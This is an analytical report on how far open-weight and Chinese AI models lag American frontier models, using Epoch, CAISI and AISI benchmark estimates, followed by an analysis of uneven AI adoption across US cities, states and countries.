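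A lab can stay ahead even if each of its secrets lasts only a few months, as long as it finds new improvements about as fast as the old ones spread. The known cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. The method behind o1 became famous because OpenAI sold a product that showed it off, but nobody outside the labs can say how long a hidden training trick stays secret.

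## How many months behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

The lag in model capability is easier to measure than the other lags because know-how that reaches a developer in Hangzhou or Paris ends up in a model, which anyone can test. Even so, estimates published in 2026 put the best open-weight models from five weeks to ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

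Some researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones, and others compare Chinese models with American ones. By 2026 the two comparisons overlapped almost completely, because the leading Chinese developers publish most of their weights and the leading American labs don't.

### How to count the months

To measure a lag, a researcher takes a follower's new model, looks for the earliest leading model that scored at least as high, and counts the months between the two releases:

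lag = (follower's release date) − (release date of the earliest leading model with the same or a higher score)

Measuring the lag in months requires a score that is comparable across years, and no single test stays useful for long enough. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests. It estimates how hard each test is, then finds the capability score that best explains each model's results, so that models given different tests can be compared. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on the resulting index.

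Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch gives it a score of 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scores 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scores 158.6. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to match or exceed K3's score, so K3 was 4.4 months behind. That slightly understates the lag, since OpenAI probably reached K3's level between its two releases. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex gives 5.3 months, which slightly overstates it.

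The lag grows by a month every month until a follower releases a better model, and then it drops. On 15 July the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the first American model to score at least as high had come out 7.1 months earlier. The release of K3 the next day cut the lag to 4.4 months. A measurement taken just after a big Chinese release will therefore be lower than average. Anything that makes Chinese developers release models less often, such as a shortage of chips, would raise the average lag.

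### The published estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been behind by an average of about three months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3 months) and about 7 points since January 2023. In May 2026 it found an average gap of four months and 8 points for the first five months of that year. The increase may mean little, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had switched from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

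The four months and the 8 points look inconsistent. By one estimate the best models have been gaining about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, so the leaders should have needed more than four months to gain 8 points:

8 points ÷ 15 points a year × 12 months a year ≈ 6.4 months

Epoch's own estimate of the pace, 14 points a year, gives 6.9 months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch defined catching up. To account for error in its scores, Epoch recalculated them many times on random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat an older closed model in at least 5% of these reruns, so a model that was probably slightly worse could pass. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months, close to the converted figure. Six months is the better estimate of how far behind open-weight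 models probably are, though the lenient rule is useful for estimating when one might already be as good as an older closed model.

Epoch AI also compared Chinese and American models from 2023 to the end of 2025. On average the Chinese models were seven months behind. The lag never fell below four months, and it peaked at 14 because no Chinese developer passed the original GPT-4 until May 2024.

Chinese models were seven months behind, while open-weight models were only three months behind over nearly the same years. The difference is partly due to Meta, an American company whose open-weight Llama 3.1 roughly matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024. Epoch also used a stricter rule for the Chinese comparison, counting two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

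Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) put China less than six months behind the United States. Only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel. Israel was the furthest behind, at 11 months.

A country's lag depends on which developers are counted as its own. Epoch listed models from Google DeepMind, which is American-owned, as both American and British in its comparison with China, but as only American in a later dataset. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on Epoch's index in November 2025, so Britain was level with the frontier by the first classification and some months behind by the second.

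France may have fallen further behind since Microsoft's report. Mistral's Medium 3.5, from April 2026, scores about the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's o1 did in December 2024, a lag of about 16 months. But Microsoft used a different set of tests, and other French models may do better.

Other researchers have used different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on benchmarks, some of them private, that it had chosen before seeing the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to plot the lag of the 23 open-weight models that had set a new record for open-weight models. Another 2026 analysis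 used 17 benchmarks. For each one, it measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score and an open-weight model crossing the same score, usually in steps of 5 percentage points.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, average since 2023 | 3 |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | China and the United States | Under 6 |
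| Epoch AI | Models to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, average for 2026 | 4, or 6 with strict matching |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 8–10 on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on the Artificial Analysis index | 2–3.5 |
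| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4–7 |

The earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AISI, used other people's data to put the general lag at four to eight months, a range that covers most of the estimates in the table.

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests affects the estimated lag more than the choice of month. The next table applies the same counting rule to three Chinese models released within 12 weeks of one another. The Epoch column uses strict matching on Epoch's published scores.

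| Model | Release | Developer's own results | Artificial Analysis index | CAISI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | About 2 months | 2.2 months | About 8 months | 8.5 months |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 0.6 to 2 months, for coding | 3.4 months | About 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | About a week | 1.2 months | No overall figure | 4.4 months |

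Developers pick the tests they publish, so their own results give the shortest lags. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Epoch's scores are consistent with CAISI's here, although Epoch uses a different mix of tests.

Questions from public tests circulate online with their answers, so they can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also train on similar problems to raise the score. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three public maths tests, scoring 97% against 92% on one of them. But on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles that few people besides its makers have seen, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus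 4.6 scored 63%.

Public tests can also become too easy to show a difference between models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview all scored at least 95% on the same three maths tests, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

CAISI also combined its tests into one scale, on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The difference implies that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

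Private tests can be unfair to open-weight models too. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server makes a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. CAISI belongs to the American government, which has an interest in American models coming out ahead, but it committed to its tests in advance, and AISI's separate hacking tests produced a similar result for GLM-5.2. Both institutes found its hacking skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. AISI estimated a longer lag of nearly seven months on simulated multi-step attacks, though it cautioned that it had run fewer of those.

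Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger. Computers can check many of the answers, so developers can easily train models on these tasks, which is partly why the index gives short lags. scaling01 still thinks the index is a good guide to everyday usefulness. If so, a company choosing a model for routine office work might reasonably treat Chinese models as two or three months behind, while a mathematician would find them much further behind.

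Distillation may also raise test scores more than ability. A student model that has seen a teacher's answers to thousands of coding problems will do well on similar problems, but may do worse on unfamiliar work than its scores suggest. This would fit the pattern of public and private test results, but so would ordinary training for the tests. Nobody has separated the two effects.

These series also differ on when the lag was longest. On the Artificial Analysis index, it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and then shrank. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew. The December 2024 peak is probably an artifact of the index. As yaroslavvb notes, the current index relies on hard tests on which old models score close to zero, so their order is unreliable. On Epoch's scores, V3 was only about 3.5 months behind,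 and R1 was about one month behind the full version of o1.

Epoch's scores therefore support the view that the lag grew after R1. DeepSeek went from one month behind in January 2025 to 8.5 months behind with V4 Pro in April 2026. In hacking, though, AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The lag in general ability may have grown while the lag in hacking shrank, or the lag may have been unusually short when R1 came out, which would make R1 a misleading starting point.

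### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

Many people thought K3 had ended the argument. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

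They had some good evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and behind only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old. The Decoder reported that K3 also became the first Chinese model to lead a ranking in which people compare web pages built by models. It scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631. On the usual scale for such rankings, that is a modest lead, and people would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

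Moonshot's own results were more mixed than the headlines suggested. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests the company chose, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and that none tested hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics.

K3 did badly when other people tested it in two of those fields. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems that Epoch keeps mostly private, it solved about 39%, while the best American models solved close to 90%. OpenAI has had access to some FrontierMath problems, which may have raised its models' scores, but Anthropic's models also scored far above K3. In early results, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

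The British and American institutes jointly tested K3's hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and the leading American models got through 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and beat GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps.

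The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the weak hacking results. That is plausible, because American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so a competitor that trains on their models' answers would get few good examples. But Moonshot may have put less effort into its model's hacking ability, since it didn't publish any hacking results.

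Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and more likely six. He thought it was further behind in pretraining than in the late stages of training, and noted that its published scores came from its most expensive setting, which uses far more text per answer than the American models typically do. scaling01 estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months from Epoch's index. Both wrote within days of the release, but Epoch's later score for K3 gives the same range as scaling01's estimate.

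K3's point gap gives a similar figure. Fable 5 scored 162.5, which is 5.2 points more than K3, or about 4.4 months at 14 points a year. The best short answer for general ability in the summer of 2026 is therefore four to six months, and the analysts who spoke of weeks were wrong. They were right about building web pages, where K3 was ahead.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max followed on 2 August with a score of 156.4, about 4.9 months behind the leaders, so K3 was not a fluke. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only American developers with a model that scored higher than K3 on Epoch's index. Google's best score was below K3's. xAI released Grok 4.5 a week before K3, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 the next day, but both models were about seven months behind the leaders. China therefore trailed two San Francisco companies by four or five months, rather than the United States as a whole.

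### Models that the labs have not released

All these estimates measure the lag from one public release to another and include only models that outsiders have tested. Epoch warned that its estimate might understate the true gap because the leading labs do not always release their most capable models.

The unreleased Claude Mythos Preview shows how much this can matter. Anthropic's staff had it by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch had no score for it, so scaling01 estimated one of about 161, with a range of 158 to 166, by converting Anthropic's own figures. When K3 came out in July, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for 4.7 months, and K3 still scored nearly 4 points below that estimate. K3's lag behind Mythos was already longer than 4.4 months and still growing.

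Comparing when two models reached the same score shows how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. It doesn't show how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which depends on how fast the follower is improving. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score on the Artificial Analysis index after 3.4 months, but it scored 51 when Fable 5 already scored 60.

scaling01 tried to forecast the wait by extending each developer's trend. On that basis Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's level around 23 December 2026, with a 90% range from early November to late February. That is 8.6 months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and ten months after its staff got it. The forecast used scaling01's own preliminary score for K3, 155.5, but Epoch has since scored K3 at 157.3. From the higher score, at the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 estimated for Moonshot, the date would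 move forward to about October. Even then, Moonshot would have been eight months behind Anthropic's staff.

scaling01 also guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained the successors to their public models when K3 arrived, and that nobody would have talked about China catching up if those models had been on sale. Later disclosures support the guess about training, since Anthropic's Model 2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both in existence by the end of July.

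But Chinese developers hold models back for a while too. Moonshot must have finished K3 some time before 16 July, so the lag between the labs themselves is:

lag between labs = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If OpenAI held GPT-5.4 Pro for two months before releasing it and Moonshot held K3 for one (both numbers are invented), K3's true lag would be 5.4 months instead of 4.4. scaling01 thinks American labs test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add about a month to the true lag. Neither company has published the dates needed to calculate the true lag.

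## Do people in San Francisco use AI more than people in New York and the rest of the United States?

San Franciscans probably use AI more than New Yorkers, mostly at work. But the lead looks small when researchers count users, and Washington is ahead of both cities. New models reach San Francisco and New York on the same day, so any difference in use comes from the people who live there, their jobs and their employers' rules.

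### Figures for the two cities

In the first quarter of 2026, the share of working-age people using AI in the 35 most populous US metropolitan areas ranged from just over 25% in Pittsburgh to almost 40% in Washington, according to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026). Misra and colleagues calculated these figures from Microsoft's county estimates. San Francisco and New York both fall within that range, so the gap between them is less than 15 percentage points. Misra and colleagues name Washington, Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta among the top areas and conclude that high use is not limited to traditional technology hubs.

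San Francisco's metropolitan area includes Oakland and Hayward, and New York's reaches into New Jersey, so neither figure describes the neighbourhoods where AI researchers live. The estimates also can't show how many months one city is behind the other. Microsoft published the first of them in May 2026, so they don't cover the years when AI use was taking off.

San Francisco businesses are ahead in AI use in the Census Bureau's business survey. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, and whether they plan to within six months. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik, 2025) used answers from about 164,500 companies between September 2023 and April 2025, when the national share using AI rose from about 4% to just above 7%. San Francisco led and New York grew more slowly in both current and planned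 use, and Malik saw a widening gap between firms on the two coasts.

The differences were still small. Between 78% and 86% of firms in the big metropolitan areas said they were not using AI, so any two areas differed by at most about 8 points. Among states, California ranked below Colorado and Arizona in the West, and New York ranked second in the Northeast, behind Massachusetts. Malik considered the differences between states too small to be meaningful. In September 2026, BKReader reported that New York's businesses were still behind the country in AI use.

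Some of the gap between cities comes from the kinds of firms they have. Over the whole period, 15.6% of firms in the information industry used AI, compared with 5.9% in finance and insurance and 1.6% in hotels and restaurants. If ten of every hundred firms in a city were software companies instead of restaurants, the city's overall rate would be about 1.4 percentage points higher, even if its firms used AI no more than others in their industries, which is a big difference when the national rate is 7%.

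### Daily use at work in the Bay Area

*The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) has better evidence on how intensively people use AI, though it covers only California and so leaves out New York. It reports a summer 2025 survey by Carnegie California, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment. Employed people in the Bay Area were more likely than those in Los Angeles, or in California as a whole, to use AI every day at work. They were also more likely to say that it had made them more productive and that they were very interested in training. The statewide figures include the Bay Area, so the gap between the Bay Area and the rest of the state must be wider than the published one.

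More than half of Bay Area workers said that AI had changed their career path, shifted their career focus or made them consider how it might affect their job prospects. Most workers elsewhere in California said it had not affected their careers or plans. The effects counted range widely, from leaving law for an AI start-up to having once worried about AI. But everyone got the same question, so its wording alone can't easily explain the difference.

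On most of the questions about work, Los Angeles residents answered more like people in the Central Valley, California's farming region, than like people in the Bay Area, even though Los Angeles has many universities and professional firms. Klaus and Baldassare point out that Los Angeles had a different experience of AI, which was one of the main issues in the Hollywood strikes of 2023. A large city can therefore differ from San Francisco for reasons that have little to do with adopting AI later.

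Bay Area residents were less likely than other Californians to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but more worried about bias, false answers and lower-quality work. That fits with Bay Area residents using AI more, since daily users see more of its mistakes. However, Klaus and Baldassare don't compare people in the same occupations. The Bay Area has unusually many programmers, and a programmer in San Diego may use AI just as often as one in San Francisco.

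### Why Texas can beat California

Microsoft and Anthropic both publish data for every state. Microsoft estimates how many people use AI at all, and Anthropic's index measures usage of Claude. The Microsoft figures below come from Lichtenberg's *America's new AI map shows something surprising* (2026). Where they overlap with the figures in Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026), they are 0.1 or 0.2 points higher.

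| Place | Working-age people using AI, first quarter of 2026 | Claude usage index, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | 40.6% | 3.82 |
| Utah | 35.9% | About 3.8 |
| Texas | 35.4% | Below 1.58 |
| California | 34.1% | 2.13 |
| New York | 32.9% | 1.58 |
| United States | 31.3% | 1 |

New York State ranked 14th in Microsoft's count, behind Georgia and Illinois. The second half of the popular saying, that New York is ahead of everywhere else, is therefore wrong about the number of users. New York ranked fourth on Anthropic's index, closer to its reputation.

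California leads New York by only 1.2 points in Microsoft's count. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) reports that the national share had risen three points since the end of 2025, and it rose another 1.7 points in the second quarter of 2026. If California was gaining users at one of those rates, New York was between five and nine weeks behind. This estimate is rough, because an error of one point in either state's figure would nearly double the lag or almost remove it.

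California's figure is also a poor measure of AI use in San Francisco, which has only about 2% of the state's population. If every working-age person in the city used AI, instead of the 34% typical of the state, California's figure would be about 1.4 points higher. New York City has over two fifths of its state's population, so it affects that state's figure much more. Juan Lavista Ferres, who runs the Microsoft lab behind the estimates, told Lichtenberg that his team had not yet analysed the big cities in depth.

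Texas can have slightly more AI users for its population than California and still use Claude much less, because Microsoft counts each user once, while Anthropic's index counts conversations. A San Francisco programmer who has 50 conversations a day with Claude adds 50 times as much to the index as someone in Dallas who has one. Claude's popularity with programmers may also widen the gap.

Texas has other advantages in a simple count of users. Misra and colleagues link high use in Dallas and Houston to corporate and energy-sector jobs. Texas also has large universities, and in Brazos County, home of Texas A&M, 64.5% of working-age people use AI. Lavista Ferres thought Texas's rapid population growth was connected to its high use, though he called this only a correlation. But Texas's 1.3-point lead may not be real, because Microsoft's method understates use in places where the keenest users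 have Macs.

### Bigger differences than the one between the two cities

Counties within one state can differ far more than California and New York do. Colorado Politics' *About one-third of Coloradans use AI, Microsoft report finds* (2026) reports that AI use ranged from 43.7% in Boulder County, which has a large university and many technology companies, to 9.3% in rural Custer County, with Denver at 34.4%. The 34-point gap between Boulder and Custer counties is wider than the 20-point gap between the District of Columbia and West Virginia, the lowest-ranked state.

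AI use is highest in college towns. Williamsburg, Virginia, home of the College of William & Mary, came first in the country at about 73%. Counties where more than a tenth of residents are aged 18 to 24 averaged 28.6%, compared with 20.3% in other counties. Misra and colleagues' model partly assumes this pattern for small counties, but surveys by Pew and Gallup have also found more AI use among younger adults, so much of the effect is probably real.

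Rural areas are much further behind. Metropolitan counties averaged 32.9% and rural ones 16.2%, and Lavista Ferres said a large gap remained after controlling for age and income. Rural counties would be about 17 months behind even if metropolitan counties had gained three points every quarter since they were at 16.2%, and about two and a half years behind if the gain had been 1.7 points. By this measure, New York is weeks behind California, and rural Montana is years behind both.

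Some of that gap may never close. In a survey that Microsoft cites, 53% of people in urban areas thought AI was likely to act in the public's best interest, compared with 38% in rural areas. Someone who distrusts AI might start using it later, or not at all.

### Jobs explain more than money

Richer American states use Claude more per person, as richer countries do. Anthropic found in its August 2025 data that a state with 1% higher output per person had about 1.8% higher use per person, compared with 0.7% for a country. But income predicts use less accurately for states than for countries, because states are scattered much more widely around the trend.

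The January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that the share of a state's workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in Claude use between states. Each 1% relative increase in that share goes with 0.36% more use per person, so a state with twice the share would have about 28% more use per person (2^0.36 ≈ 1.28).

Anthropic then extended this to every occupation. It compared the mix of jobs in each state with the mix of tasks people give Claude, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. States whose jobs more closely matched these tasks used Claude more. Use was higher in states with more designers and lower in states with more truck drivers. Misra and colleagues found a similar pattern in Microsoft's data on AI use in general. Counties with more professional services, information, finance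 or health care had higher use, even after controlling for age, income and how urban the county was.

It makes sense that jobs matter more than income within a rich country, since most Americans have internet access and can use a chatbot for free. Whether they keep using one depends more on whether it helps with their daily work. People in the District of Columbia were unusually likely to ask Claude to edit documents and look things up. Californians were unusually likely to ask for help with code and New Yorkers with finance, while people in Hawaii asked about tourism-related tasks at twice the national rate.

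New York also had the highest share of Claude use for work of any state in November 2025. That could mean that New Yorkers use Claude a lot for work, or that they use it little for anything else. They probably still do less work with it per person than Californians, who used Claude about 35% more per person in August. If 46% of Californians' conversations were for work, as was the case worldwide, New York's share would have to be about 62% for New Yorkers to do as much work with Claude.

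The link between jobs and use also gives a rough estimate of the gap between the two cities. CBRE counts almost as many technology workers in the Bay Area as in the New York area, which has two and a half to three times as many people. If the pattern between states also holds between cities, the difference in jobs alone would make people in the Bay Area use Claude 40% to 50% more than people around New York. If use per person doubled every six months, which is an invented rate, that would be a lead of about three months, close to what people in the industry say.

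But a lag that comes from the mix of jobs differs from the popular claim, because it would not put a programmer in Brooklyn three months behind one in San Francisco. The two might use AI in the same way, and San Francisco's average would still be higher because it has more programmers. None of the state or county data compares people in the same jobs in the two cities.

### How fast are the states converging?

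Mississippi had the lowest index in August 2025, at 0.21, according to Brookings' *AI seems everywhere but regional readiness is uneven*. People in the District of Columbia therefore used Claude about 18 times as much per person as people in Mississippi. Anthropic has tried to estimate how long such differences will last, with a model in which every state drifts towards the national average of 1:

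index this quarter = (index last quarter)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1. If β were exactly 1, nothing would change, and the lower it is, the faster the states converge. Taking logarithms shows why:

ln(index this quarter) = β × ln(index last quarter)

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the logarithm of a state's index measures how far the state is from average, in proportional terms. Each quarter that distance shrinks to β times what it was. The number of quarters it takes to halve is:

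half-life = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(β)

The model measures gaps as ratios, so a state with an index of 2 is halfway to the average of 1 when its index falls to about 1.4, not 1.5. In the model, no state ever reaches exactly 1, so Anthropic also calculated how long it would take to close 90% of the gap.

| β | What it represents | Half-life | Time to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Typical technology of the 20th century | 17 years | 57 years |
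| 0.89 | Claude, corrected for noise | 18 months | 4.9 years |
| 0.86 | Claude, corrected, with populous states counting for more | 14 months | 3.8 years |
| 0.77 | Claude, without the correction | 8 months | 2.2 years |

With a β of 0.89, California's index would fall from 2.13 in August 2025 to 1.96 after one quarter and 1.46 after six. New York's would fall from 1.58 to 1.26 over those six quarters, so California's lead over New York would shrink from 35% to 16%.

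The estimate of 0.77 came from simply comparing each state's index in August 2025 with its index in November. That comparison includes the false convergence that noise in the samples creates. Under standard assumptions, the size of the error is easy to work out:

estimated β = true β × (share of the variation in the first quarter's figures that is real)

If a tenth of the variation in August were noise, the estimate would be 0.9 even if no state were catching up. Anthropic would then report a half-life of about 20 months for the gaps between states.

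To correct for this, Anthropic used two-stage least squares. It predicted each state's August index from the state's mix of jobs, then used the predictions in place of the measured figures. A state's mix of jobs predicts its Claude use well but is unrelated to which conversations happened to be sampled, so the predictions should leave out the sampling noise. This raised β from 0.77 to 0.89. If 0.89 is right, about 13% of the variation in the August figures was noise.

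The corrected estimates are also much less precise. Only the 0.89 estimate differed significantly from 1, and only at the lenient 10% level, so the data were nearly consistent with no convergence. Anthropic summarized its results as implying parity in two to five years and warned that they came from only three months of data.

### From two years to nine

In March 2026, a new *Anthropic Economic Index report* that included data from February estimated that the states would reach parity in five to nine years. If "parity" still meant closing 90% of the gap, that range corresponds to a β between about 0.89 and 0.94, and a half-life between 1.5 and 2.7 years. The states were still converging, but more slowly. The five states with the highest use per person had 30% of the total in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026, compared with the roughly 10% they would have if every state were equal.

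Even the slower estimate of convergence may be too fast, because the index misses programmers who move from chat to Claude Code. Between August and February, the share of chat conversations about computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18%. This would lower the index in states with many programmers, making them seem to converge with the rest even if their lead in total Claude use was growing. Anthropic's correction can't remove this error because it relies on each state's mix of jobs, and the error depends on that same mix.

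The model also assumes that every state will eventually reach the same level of use, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's own finding that jobs explain most of the differences. Washington, D.C. will probably always have more lawyers and policy analysts than Mississippi. Unless Claude becomes as useful to farm workers and truck drivers as to office workers, use in the two places may settle at different levels, and there would be no "years to parity" to estimate. A better model would estimate a separate long-run level for each state, based on its jobs, and measure how quickly the state approaches it. That might show that New York is already close to its long-run level and that the remaining difference with California is permanent.

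Later figures will be harder to compare with these because in June 2026 Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous ones and began to group chat with Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. A change in a state's index could come from the new method.

Anthropic's comparison with older technologies also needs care. In January it said that Claude was spreading across the country about ten times as fast as important 20th-century technologies, which it assumed took about 50 years to spread. Its March estimate would make Claude five to ten times as fast. The 50-year figure comes from Kalyani and colleagues (2025), who found that hiring for jobs related to a new technology takes around 50 years to spread fully from place to place.

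It's not surprising that AI use spreads faster than AI hiring. A person in rural Mississippi can open a Claude account in a few minutes, but a company that wants to hire machine-learning engineers there has to find some or persuade them to move. A fair comparison would set the spread of Claude across states against that of search engines or smartphones, or the spread of AI jobs against that of the jobs Kalyani and colleagues studied. AI jobs don't seem to be spreading unusually fast. According to Brookings, 30 metropolitan areas still had two thirds of the country's AI job postings in 2025.

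## How far behind are other countries in using AI?

The United States builds most frontier models but ranks 21st in the share of people who use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 31.3% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 70.1% of people in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4% in Singapore and 47.8% in France. The world average was 17.8%. In the second quarter, the average rose to 18.8% and the United States stayed in 21st place, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

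Microsoft says the American ranking is partly due to size, because AI tools are harder to introduce across such a large workforce than in a small, centralised economy like Singapore's, according to Info Data's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026). But no state matches the leading countries, as some parts of the United States should if size were the main reason. In the first quarter, the District of Columbia, at 40.6%, would have ranked 11th in the world, and Utah, at 35.9%, just behind Sweden. France, Spain and Britain also have large workforces, and all three were above 40%.

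Countries can change places quickly. In the first half of 2025 the American share was 26.3%, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). South Korea's was about 25.9%. A year later the United States had reached 33.0% and South Korea 40.6%. South Korea had passed 33% around the turn of the year, so the United States went from roughly level with South Korea to about five months behind.

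Some estimates of worldwide use are much higher. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) reports Stanford's AI Index finding that generative AI reached about 53% of the world's population within three years. That would be more than 4 billion people, over three times the 1.2 billion users Microsoft counted in 2025. The 53% probably describes survey respondents, most of whom live in places with good internet access.

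### The gap between richer and poorer countries

Microsoft divides the world into a richer "Global North" and a poorer "Global South". It has published four pairs of figures for the two groups since the start of 2025. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* reports the latest pair.

| Period | Richer countries, % using AI | Poorer countries, % using AI | Point gap | Ratio |
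|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The share of people using AI grew by about a quarter in both groups, 26% in the richer countries and 24% in the poorer ones. The richer countries gained almost 6 percentage points from a starting share of 23%, while the poorer ones gained just over 3 from 13%. Microsoft calls this a widening divide, and the gap did widen in percentage points. In the latest quarter, the share grew slightly faster in the poorer countries (5.2%) than in the richer ones (4.7%), though rounding could account for that difference.

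The point gap will probably shrink eventually even if nothing else changes, because richer countries will run out of new users first. In the invented cities of Alder and Birch, the point gap rose and then fell while the lag stayed at two quarters.

The lag between richer and poorer countries is harder to estimate, because Microsoft's series starts too late. Poorer countries reached 16.2% in the middle of 2026, and richer countries were already at 22.9% a year before that. The lag is therefore more than a year, and the rest depends on how long the richer countries took to climb the 6.7 points from 16.2% to 22.9%:

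lag = 12 months + 6.7 points ÷ (points gained per month before mid-2025)

Over the following year richer countries gained about 0.5 points a month, which gives a lag of 26 months. If they had been gaining only 0.3 points a month, their pace in the second half of 2025, the lag would be 34 months. The lag can't be much more than three and a half years, since ChatGPT only came out in November 2022. Two to three years is a reasonable estimate.

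Poorer countries may need longer than that to reach the 28.8% usage rate that richer countries have now. At the latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, reaching it would take about four years. It could take less time if growth speeds up, as it usually does in the middle of an adoption curve.

### What Claude use adds

Anthropic's data measure how much people use one product, Claude, and show a much larger difference between countries. Use per person is about 0.7% higher for each 1% of extra income per person, so a country twice as rich would use Claude about 62% more per person (2^0.7 ≈ 1.62).

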